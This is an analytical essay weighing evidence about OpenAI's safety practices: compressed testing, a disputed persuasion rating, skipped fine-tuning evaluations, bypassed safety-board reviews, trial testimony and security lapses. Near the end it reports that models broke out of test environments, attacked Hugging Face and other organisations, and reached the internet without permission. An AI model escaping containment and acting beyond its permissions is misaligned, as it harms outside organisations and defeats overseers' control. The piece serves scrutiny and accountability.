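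GPT-4o was probably far enough from dangerous in most categories to leave a lot of room for testing error. Given ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises, it solved 19 per cent of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1 per cent at professional level. It failed all 100 attempts at a full test of whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. Hurried testers might have misread a score slightly, but they would have been unlikely to miss expert hacking ability. According to the Post, employees had expected the model to pass and were dismayed mainly that OpenAI had treated its new protocol as an afterthought. Their complaint was about what would happen if OpenAI tested a later, more dangerous model in the same way.

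The Post quoted two former employees whose comments are weaker evidence than they appear. Saunders described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February and cannot have seen the GPT-4o tests first-hand. Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, said that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies or use credible methods. He was criticising self-regulation in general and made no claim about DeepMind's own tests.

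### The persuasion result that came after launch

GPT-4o came closest to OpenAI's risk limit on persuasion, its ability to change people's minds. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still included persuasion among its four risk categories, each rated low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if every rating was medium or below after safeguards.

On 27 September 2024, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation, which Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* summarises. According to Beebom's paraphrase, later investigations found that GPT-4o "surpassed OpenAI's standards for persuasion", and researchers worked on a fix after the release. This claim is more serious than one about a short timetable because it concerns what was found about the model.

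The word "standards" is ambiguous. OpenAI could still release a model that crossed the threshold from low to medium risk, but one that crossed from medium to high needed further safeguards first. Four days later, Kahn and colleagues confirmed parts of the Journal's account with their own sources and removed most of the doubt about which threshold was meant. A source told them that a safety researcher had discovered after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold, and had told others at the company that it "might actually present a 'high' risk".

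OpenAI told Axios, in *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), that GPT-4o was "rated medium on our cautious scale and did not reach high risk levels". It told Fortune that the higher ratings found after the rollout came from flawed test methods and did not reflect the model's actual risk. It also pointed to the hundreds of millions of people who had used GPT-4o safely since May. That last argument is weak for persuasion risk, since people who have been talked into a false belief by a chatbot will not usually report it as a safety incident.

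In its answer to Fortune, OpenAI did not deny that someone had tested GPT-4o after launch and obtained a higher rating, but it said the rating was wrong.

The system card is dated 8 August 2024, after the launch but before the press reports. In it, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion. It measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots shifted participants' opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. Overall, the AI material was no more persuasive than the human material, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put it narrowly over the medium threshold. OpenAI rated the voice version low. In a separate study of that version, with more than 3,800 participants, conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person, and its audio clips shifted them 78 per cent as much as human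 ones.

OpenAI had registered its thresholds in advance, so it could not have changed them after seeing the scores, but it could still have made a mistake elsewhere in the test. For example, if a second team repeated the text experiment with duller human articles for comparison, GPT-4o would look more persuasive even though the model was the same. A flaw of that kind would fit OpenAI's explanation. Kahn and colleagues do not report what the flaw was, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was large enough to turn a medium rating into a high one.

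On every account, the researcher found the result after the launch, so the executives who approved GPT-4o in May were not withholding it. At least by the time the press asked, OpenAI disputed the result, saying the measurement was faulty. The fix that Beebom mentions is a little hard to reconcile with that explanation, since a faulty measurement is no reason to repair the model. But researchers might have begun the repair before anyone spotted the flaw.

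Whether OpenAI withheld the result depends on when the test produced the higher rating, and neither the company nor the newspapers' sources gave that date. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the text model "did not score higher than Medium risk". If the higher rating came after 8 August, that sentence was accurate when published, and the public went at most seven weeks without a correction. If the rating came earlier, the sentence is accurate only if one excludes a test that OpenAI had decided not to trust. The company may have had good reasons to distrust the test, but readers would still have wanted to know that one of its own researchers had obtained a higher score and why the company had rejected it, and the card's section on persuasion mentions neither.

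This case partly meets the first of the three conditions for a suppressed finding, because a specific result existed, though OpenAI disputes that it showed any danger. The second condition is uncertain, because the researcher told "others internally", who may or may not have included the people in charge. The third depends on the missing date. This is the closest that the record of rushed testing comes to a hidden result about a model's capabilities, but it falls short of proof. The dated test report and the memo that explained the flaw would probably settle the question.

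A dispute like this one is less likely to arise again because OpenAI may no longer measure persuasion before a launch, which would leave staff no awkward score to argue about afterwards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use after release. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment. That opinion makes it somewhat more believable that the test's method was flawed.

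Fortune reported similar complaints about o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI unveiled on 12 September 2024. A source told the magazine that some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release, and that Altman had pushed for a quick launch to impress investors. In October, a team was reportedly still refining the model's answers to make them more helpful and safer, a step normally finished before release. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of the board's safety committee, replied that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". Neither the source nor the two directors cited a particular test result, so this remains a disagreement about whether o1 was ready.

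### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its newest models, sometimes less than a week according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person familiar with the testing of o3, a reasoning model then close to release: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

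The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the change if the periods cover different work. GPT-4o's testing lasted about ten weeks if counted from the first outside red teamers in March until launch, but only one week if limited to the last round of Preparedness tests. The six months for GPT-4 may also include time that staff spent building safeguards. The secondhand accounts of the Financial Times report do not break the periods down. Still, different ways of counting could not plausibly explain a drop from months to days, and OpenAI defended the shorter periods rather than denying them.

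A person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. If OpenAI had stopped testing after a week, it would have released GPT-4 without knowing about them and could have left them out of the system card in good faith.

Short testing makes such misses more likely because testers find many hazards by exploring. Somebody has to think of an odd request, notice that the answer is worrying, and try variations until the pattern is clear. A simple model with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that each hazard in a new AI system takes a random time to surface, two months on average, and that an undiscovered hazard is equally likely to turn up on any day. The share that testers have found after *t* months is then

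1 − e^(−*t*/2)

where e is about 2.718. A week is 0.23 months, which gives about 11 per cent. Six months gives about 95 per cent.

The last column of the table below gives the chance that the system contains a particular hazard even though testers looked for it and found nothing. It assumes that the chance was one in five before testing.

| Length of testing | Share of hazards found | Chance the hazard is present after testers find nothing |
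|---|---|---|
| One week | 11% | 18% |
| One month | 39% | 13% |
| Two months | 63% | 8% |
| Six months | 95% | 1% |

*Illustrative figures, calculated from the assumptions above and not from any company's records.*

A week of testing that finds nothing lowers the risk only from 20 per cent to 18, while six months lowers it almost to zero. In both cases the developer can truthfully announce that its testers found no evidence of the hazard. An outsider who doesn't know how long they looked can't tell whether that reassurance is good or nearly worthless.

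The two-month average is a guess based on one remark about GPT-4, which concerned when only some capabilities emerged and so doesn't establish the average for all of them. If hazards took two days to surface on average, a week of testing would find 97 per cent of them. Longer working days would also increase the share found in a week, from 11 per cent to 25 per cent if staff worked 20 hours a day instead of eight and tested as well when exhausted as when rested.

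The formula also doesn't describe a test with a fixed list of questions. Staff can either finish 172 hacking exercises in the time available or they can't, and another month of running the same exercises would add little. In this sense, OpenAI's representative could say that one week was enough for GPT-4o. A team that finishes its list in a week has those results, but it mainly loses the chance to discover what else it should have tested, along with the time to check surprising scores. The persuasion result may be a score that needed more checking.

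### OpenAI's case for faster tests

OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient and that automated tests had allowed it to shorten the schedule. Johannes Heidecke, the head of its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The company also said it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks.

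Automation could well make part of safety testing faster. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and grade the answers, which might once have taken a group of specialists weeks. Software also doesn't tire over long hours as people do. Critics who treat the number of days spent testing as a direct measure of safety overlook these differences.

But the gain in speed would have to be large. In the illustrative model, a team that wants to find in one week what it used to find in six months must work about 26 times as fast. Automation also helps only with hazards that somebody has already learned to test for. If software can look for 60 out of 100 hazards and only inventive people can find the other 40, a week of testing with software 26 times as fast as the old methods finds 57 of the 60. People working at the old pace find about four of the 40. The total is 61, compared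 with 95 in six months of ordinary testing, and nearly all the missed hazards are ones that nobody had learned to test for.

In the same month as the Financial Times report, a sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's automated tests. This shows that a model can score well and still have a fault that human testers notice by talking to it.

OpenAI could check its claim by running its current automated tests on the early version of GPT-4, which it presumably still has. Testers took two months to find dangerous capabilities in that version, and the check would show whether the automated tests expose the same ones within days. The result would make the tests look slightly better than they are, because their designers already know what GPT-4 could do. In a fairer trial, one team would train hidden hazards into a model and another team, which doesn't know what they are, would look for them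 on the normal launch schedule. OpenAI could also keep testing each model for six months after release and publish everything it found late. If those late findings remained few and minor, the company would have good evidence that a few days are enough.

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff also called it bad practice to test a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model, and then release a later one, The Decoder reports. A company in a hurry may do this because a model keeps changing until shortly before launch. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That is plausible when the last changes are minor, and the company could support it by repeating a sample of the tests on the released version and publishing both sets of scores. Without those scores, a customer who reads a system card has to trust that the results describe the product they are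 using.

### The tests on specially trained versions

Adler's complaint, that developers leave specially trained versions of their models untested, would stand even if OpenAI restored the six months.

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can get a misleadingly low score on a test of dangerous knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it refuses 70 per cent of a set of questions about making a pathogen and answers 80 per cent of the rest correctly, for a score of 24 per cent. If testers train a copy that never refuses, and it is equally good at the questions the original declined, it scores 80 per cent. A user who found a way round the original's refusals, or a thief who stole the model and retrained it, could get the same knowledge.

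Fine-tuning the copy on specialist material can add skill as well as remove its reluctance to answer. The increase in score is an estimate of what a well-resourced attacker could get. It also gives some warning about the next model, which may reach the same level without special training.

OpenAI ran one of the more demanding safety tests on GPT-4o, the model whose launch it had hurried. It asked experts and novices questions about creating a biological threat and randomly assigned them to answer using the internet, the ordinary model, or a research-only version trained to respond without refusing. OpenAI published the pass rates in the system card and rated the biological risk low.

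According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI ran the promised fine-tuning tests only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, the company mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for any newer model. An older model's score after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what a better reasoner could do with the same training.

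If the newspaper's sources were right, the omission is a fairly clear case of a weak process. OpenAI replied that no common standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. The lack of a standard doesn't rebut Adler's point, which was that OpenAI had promised to do more than any common standard requires. The documentation is more relevant to the charge of concealment, because a reader who studied the o3-mini report closely could see that the newer results were missing, even though OpenAI did not draw attention to the gap.

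OpenAI then changed the promise in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025. Adler wrote on X that the new text no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, but he added in the same exchange that he was "overall happy" to see the policy updated and that the company had not strictly been required to update it, Goldman and Kahn reported. The revised policy was public, so anyone willing to compare two long documents could find the reduction, though most customers will not have done so.

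The change also makes later complaints harder to prove. Before April 2025, Adler could point to a broken promise, but anyone making the same complaint after that has to argue that the risk calls for the test, which leaves more room for honest disagreement. Such promises have since acquired legal weight in California. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and might therefore have violated the state's new AI safety law. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. A violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also to promise fewer tests.

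## Were safety reviews bypassed and the board misinformed?

Former OpenAI staff and directors alleged that a model reached users before safety reviewers had seen it, and that Altman gave false accounts of what the reviewers had approved or needed to approve.

Most of this charge rests on two incidents involving the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint review panel with Microsoft. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the panel had evaluated it. The second incident is a dispute over whether Altman falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the panel to review GPT-4 Turbo, a successor that the company announced in November 2023.

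Press accounts have merged the two incidents. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* says Altman's claim concerned a review of GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". But Microsoft ran the Indian trial before OpenAI had released even the original GPT-4, so evidence about one incident doesn't prove the other.

Much of the evidence was given under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 and that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's charitable mission for profit.

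### Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India

When Kokotajlo made the Indian trial public in June 2024, Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that it had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The Indian news site was summarising an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which found that people in India had used the model without knowing it.

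Kokotajlo was only repeating what others had told him, but he was right and the company's spokesman was wrong. Microsoft's reversal went against its own interest, but it admitted only that GPT-4 was used. The claim that the panel had not cleared the trial rests on the New Yorker's reporting and court testimony from Rosie Campbell, the former policy researcher.

Microsoft publicly denied a true allegation, though Shaw's denial may have been an honest mistake. In February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Someone checking the company's records in 2024 could have found those older trials and missed the one with GPT-4.

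Microsoft's chatbot, code-named Sydney, became notorious in February 2023 after it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered it months earlier, and that one of them posted a complaint on a public forum in November 2022. It is unclear whether that person was talking to GPT-4 or an older model. If it was GPT-4, the panel would have wanted to know about the complaint before the model spread further, but nobody had hidden it.

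Campbell described the trial in court on 7 May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She wanted safety processes that people knew were "being followed reliably".

Campbell's complaint was about process. Her statement that the risk was not huge deserves weight, because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness and a dangerous model would have helped their case more than a harmless one. Given that statement, her testimony can't be used as evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI concealed a danger in India.

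But she was judging the risk with hindsight. Microsoft's 2022 trial must have taken place before OpenAI finished its six months of testing, and perhaps before the testers found the dangerous capabilities that emerged only two months in. A review is supposed to establish whether a model is harmless, so it shouldn't be skipped because the model seems harmless.

Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that GPT-4 went through the joint review, and it mentioned no exception. That may be true of the launch in March 2023, but a British official who read it would hardly have guessed that members of the public in India had already used a version of the model. Microsoft could reply that a small live trial is a cautious way to learn about a model, and that requiring the panel to approve every experiment would delay useful work. That would be a reason to write an exemption for small trials into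 the rules.

Microsoft was more responsible for the lapse than OpenAI. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If so, the panel had a basic weakness, because either company could avoid a review by not asking for one. OpenAI is more open to criticism for what it did afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

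OpenAI's directors did not learn of the trial from Altman. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. His silence was concealment only if he knew about the trial by then, and Madhyamam's summary leaves that unclear. It reports that OpenAI advised against the trial, but also that the company's leaders did not hear of it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff. A dated message informing Altman of the trial would clear up when he knew.

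### The lawyers' supposed advice on GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety panel. After speaking to Altman, she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel. Asked whether she understood Altman to have been telling the truth, she said no.

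Murati is a strong witness on this point because she heard the statement herself, checked it, and testified under oath. She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a commercial reason to think badly of OpenAI. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board for a fuller justification for firing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She said her criticism of him was entirely about management, and did not claim that the model was dangerous.

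McCauley made the same accusation in her deposition and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. It is unclear from the reports of her testimony how she knew. She may have learned of Altman's statement from Murati or from Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had emailed her about dozens of pages of examples of Altman's lies and the chaos he had caused. If so, both depositions rely on the same conversation.

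Neither deposition, as reported, shows that GPT-4 Turbo went to customers without a review. Since Murati discovered the problem, she may have made sure that the panel reviewed the model. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed that the model was released without a review when he questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on how nonprofits are run. The judge had told jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts. Schizer said that, if Molo could prove his facts, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he had no first-hand knowledge of OpenAI.

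Altman's statement may have an innocent explanation. A lawyer might have advised him that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft did not strictly require a review of an updated model, and Altman might have passed this on to Murati as permission to skip one. He might also have spoken to someone other than Kwon. Any written advice from the legal department would show whether Altman misreported it.

The answers KTVU's *Live updates* recorded from Altman's testimony on 12 May are general. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." He said he did not think he had misled people he did business with. He acknowledged a "breakdown of trust" with the board but attributed it to misunderstandings, and said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* also quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".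 He did not explain in any of these answers what the lawyers told him about GPT-4 Turbo.

### What the directors say Altman told them

Toner made a broader accusation in a podcast interview in May 2024, two years before the trial. She said that on multiple occasions Altman "gave us inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, and that this made it practically impossible for the board to know how well those processes were working. Transformer published the transcript in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

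*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an online post that went through her claims one by one, found no details or documents to support this one. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, later supplied an example in a book about OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

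This example supports the charge of misinforming the board better than GPT-4 Turbo or the Indian trial does. Altman made a specific claim about safety approvals directly to the board, and it should be possible to check that claim against the panel's records. He could have mistaken pending requests for approved ones, but the directors would still have been misinformed. The evidence is weaker than Murati's, however, because it comes from a journalist's insider sources rather than a sworn account of the meeting.

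The directors also complained about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Altman had decided on without informing them. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released it "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but on this point her account agrees with McCauley's. Launching ChatGPT without telling the nonprofit board that was supposed to supervise the business was a serious failure of governance, but it does not show that OpenAI had tested ChatGPT and found something alarming.

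McCauley told the court that the board oversaw the company mainly through reports from its managers, and that the directors had little confidence in those reports. Her complaints went well beyond safety. For instance, she accused Altman of lying to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

In the same interview, Fortune (2024) reported, Toner blamed Altman's firing in November 2023 on a pattern of dishonesty that had eroded the board's trust. She rejected speculation by some outsiders that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors.

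Her denial is evidence that no finding was suppressed. The directors had just fired Altman, and a dangerous result that he had kept from them would have been their best justification. Sutskever, who supported the firing, was chief scientist and better placed than the other directors to know of such a result. Reports of his long list of complaints describe chaos and lies, but no hidden test result. However, the directors could not have reported a result that nobody had told them about, and the public has seen only parts of Sutskever's material.

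### What the court decided

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The time limit for his claims was two to three years. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he planned to appeal.

The verdict settled no question about safety. Jurors could have voted the same way whether or not they believed Murati's deposition. Even a victory for Musk would have established only that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly. The verdict therefore neither proves that OpenAI followed its review procedures nor confirms its critics' testimony.

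The setting also affected what the public heard. Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft for OpenAI's charitable arm, and a heavy defeat for OpenAI would have helped xAI. His lawyers chose witnesses and passages of testimony that made Altman look untrustworthy. Musk was not a convincing advocate for safety himself. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI had the same problem.

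A rival of OpenAI called Campbell as a witness, but some of her answers under cross-examination were awkward for that side, which makes the rest of her testimony more credible. She conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She also admitted signing the staff letter that demanded Altman's return in November 2023, explaining that she had feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

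Her concession about xAI is consistent with her complaint, because OpenAI can be more careful than xAI and still fail to follow its own rules. The comparison would help someone choosing between the two companies' products, but a director would still need to know whether a particular model went through review.

OpenAI's best witness on safety was Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science who sits on its board. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety at the company and that in his experience it had not put profit first. Unlike most of the critics, he has seen the newer procedures from the inside. But he joined the board in August 2024, so he had no direct knowledge of what Altman had told Murati or the earlier directors.

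### From a false statement to a hidden danger

No one has identified a dangerous result that OpenAI or Microsoft withheld in any of these incidents. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what Altman knew and whom he misinformed.

| Incident | What happened, according to the critics | Classification | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft gave users the model before the joint panel had reviewed it, and Altman did not tell the board | Weak process; also a concealed process failure if Altman knew and kept quiet | The message that first informed Altman |
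| Three GPT-4 enhancements, winter 2022 | Altman told the board that the panel had approved all three, when it had approved one | Concealed process failure if he knew the true number | The panel's approvals and the board's minutes |
| Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Altman did not inform the board of the decision | Weak process in governance | Altman's messages to directors before the launch |
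| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman told Murati that the lawyers saw no need for a review | Weak process if OpenAI skipped a review it should have held; a concealed process failure if Altman also misled the board about it | The legal advice and the panel's log |

How to classify the GPT-4 Turbo case depends on who heard the false statement. Murati was an executive, so misleading her differs from misleading the board, the public or a government. But it could have had much the same effect, because she might have let the launch go ahead and assured the directors in good faith that everything was in order.

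A false statement about a review makes the company less likely to find a danger in the first place. If Murati had believed Altman and the panel had never seen the model, there would have been no panel findings to suppress.

These incidents also make it somewhat more plausible that OpenAI has hidden a finding at some point. A chief executive who misstates what a safety panel decided might also misstate what a test found, and the same directors would be relying on him. But a judgement about his reliability can't replace evidence about a particular result. It also applies less to a published system card than to a private remark, because many employees work on a card and any of them may notice a false sentence.

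Even rare false statements can do great damage to trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company properly reviews 90 of its 100 launches. Its chief executive assures the board that the review was in order for those 90 and for five of the other ten. His assurances are true 90 times out of 95, but the directors hear about only half of the lapses and can't tell which five assurances to doubt.

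A board can largely avoid this problem by getting each decision directly from the reviewers, in writing, before a launch. The directors would then not have had to ask Altman how many of the three GPT-4 enhancements the panel had approved. Written decisions would not have exposed the trial in India, because Microsoft never brought it to the panel. To catch such a lapse, the directors would also need a list of everywhere the public was using the company's models, compiled by someone other than the chief executive.

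## Were security and safety research neglected?

Some former OpenAI employees thought the company had left its models open to theft. A thief who copied a model could run it without the company's safety review and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Other former employees complained that OpenAI gave far too few resources to research on keeping more powerful models under control, despite having publicly promised resources for it.

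### The break-in that OpenAI kept quiet

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. According to The Star's reprint of that report, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI.

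OpenAI's executives told staff about the break-in at a company meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and because they did not consider the theft a threat to national security. They thought a private individual was responsible, and they knew of no link to any foreign state.

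OpenAI had some reason not to alert customers whose data was safe, but customers and officials were also relying on it to guard its technology, and a stranger had been reading its engineers' discussions. The executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual is a weaker reason for silence, because the FBI is better able to find out who a hacker works for, and a private individual can sell stolen secrets to a government. OpenAI might have wanted to avoid revealing a security flaw before fixing it, but it could still have reported the breach to the FBI confidentially.

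The break-in was a failure of security processes that OpenAI concealed from the public and the government. It was not a suppressed finding, because nobody has reported that the stolen discussions included a dangerous test result or that OpenAI kept quiet to hide one.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* that the company's failure to inform the government suggests it cannot be trusted to admit its mistakes, and that Congress should require AI companies to disclose breaches promptly. One incident is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave after a worse one, such as the theft of a finished model. But its executives did decide by themselves whether a break-in concerned national security, and a legal duty to report would take that decision away from them.

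### Aschenbrenner's memo and his dismissal

After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The New York Times described him as a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI. He later said OpenAI's security was too weak to protect its key secrets if foreign agents infiltrated the company.

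Aschenbrenner's memo gave his judgement of OpenAI's defences and did not report that a foreign government had stolen anything. The only intruder in the Times' account was apparently a private individual. But if a private individual could get in, it is fair to worry about governments, which have far more money and skilled people. By writing to the board, Aschenbrenner also made sure that the people supervising the company heard his warning.

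OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said it was for leaking other information and argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the dismissal papers and the material Aschenbrenner allegedly leaked. Settling it would help show whether OpenAI punished a critic, but it has little bearing on whether his memo was right about the company's security, because OpenAI could have had a good reason to fire him even if the memo was right.

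Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company "started investing in security years before ChatGPT". By then OpenAI had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and its new Safety and Security Committee. His appointment suggests that the company was trying to improve, but it came after the break-in and the memo.

It is also unclear how much harm a thief could have done with the AI of that time. The Times reported that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, thought the theft of its latest model would probably not be hugely harmful to society, though it might help someone do harm later. If that was also true of OpenAI's technology, the 2023 break-in was mainly a commercial loss. Aschenbrenner, however, was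 arguing about what would happen once the secrets were worth more.

### How many people could have taken GPT-4

William Saunders appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he stated that OpenAI's systems had long periods of vulnerability that would have allowed him "or hundreds of other engineers" to get around the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

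The transcript by Hendrix (2024), in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, shows that he repeated the claim aloud after Senator Richard Blumenthal had sworn him in, so it counts as sworn testimony. He said "employees" where the written version had "engineers". The written wording is probably more careful, since an engineer would be better placed than most other staff to exploit such a weakness.

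Saunders could have learned of the vulnerabilities in his daily work, but he did not describe them, say when OpenAI fixed them, or claim that anyone had used them. A security audit from 2023 would show whether his figure of "hundreds" was accurate and whether executives knew of the problem while, as Saunders put it, the company publicly claimed to take security seriously. If they knew, this could be a second concealed process failure.

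The number of people matters because a thief needs only one of them. An outsider might steal an engineer's password, or an engineer might take a bribe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each account has a one in a thousand chance of falling into a thief's hands in a given year, and that these chances are independent. If *n* accounts can reach the model, the chance that a thief gets at least one of them is

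1 − 0.999^*n*

The chance is about 1 per cent a year with ten such accounts and about 26 per cent with 300. The company could remove most of that risk by closing the vulnerabilities, even if its engineers became no more honest or careful with their passwords.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a single flaw in a shared login system could expose every account at once, so the chances are not really independent. It also leaves out the next step, in which a thief with a working account still has to copy some very large files unnoticed, which good monitoring makes harder.

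### What two employees wrote before the incidents of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The investigation, by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, also appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

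Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. The two employees told the reporters that OpenAI had added no security measures after their warning, according to the full text in DT Next. Workers had also asked about vulnerabilities in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company had dismissed their questions or acted too slowly each time.

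The reporters saw the emails containing the warning. Emails from the time are stronger evidence than recollections offered after the attack, when hindsight might lead people to remember being worried. The claim that nothing changed depends on two anonymous employees, who looked farsighted after the attack. OpenAI could rebut that claim with a dated record of any protection it added.

In remarks the Times published, which did not contradict the emails, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

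The episode is a clear case of a weak process that executives knew about. The employees complained about how OpenAI monitored its models, and the Times did not report that they had caught one escaping. It would also be a concealed process failure if the executives who received the emails then assured the board or a government that the monitoring was adequate, but the Times did not report that they did.

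OpenAI later reviewed its records and found other times when models had reached the internet without permission. Nobody had noticed these incidents, so executives could not have suppressed them before the review.

### The outside researchers' complaints

Independent security researchers gave the Times similar accounts. In July 2026, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems with the help of one of Anthropic's models. Mohan Pedhapati, a Hacktron researcher, said he could have read everything that OpenAI's employees wrote on Slack. The weakness may have been unrelated to the one from 2023, but it too would have let an intruder read staff discussions. Hacktron's finding is the best evidence from 2026 that Aschenbrenner's worry about stolen secrets was still justified.

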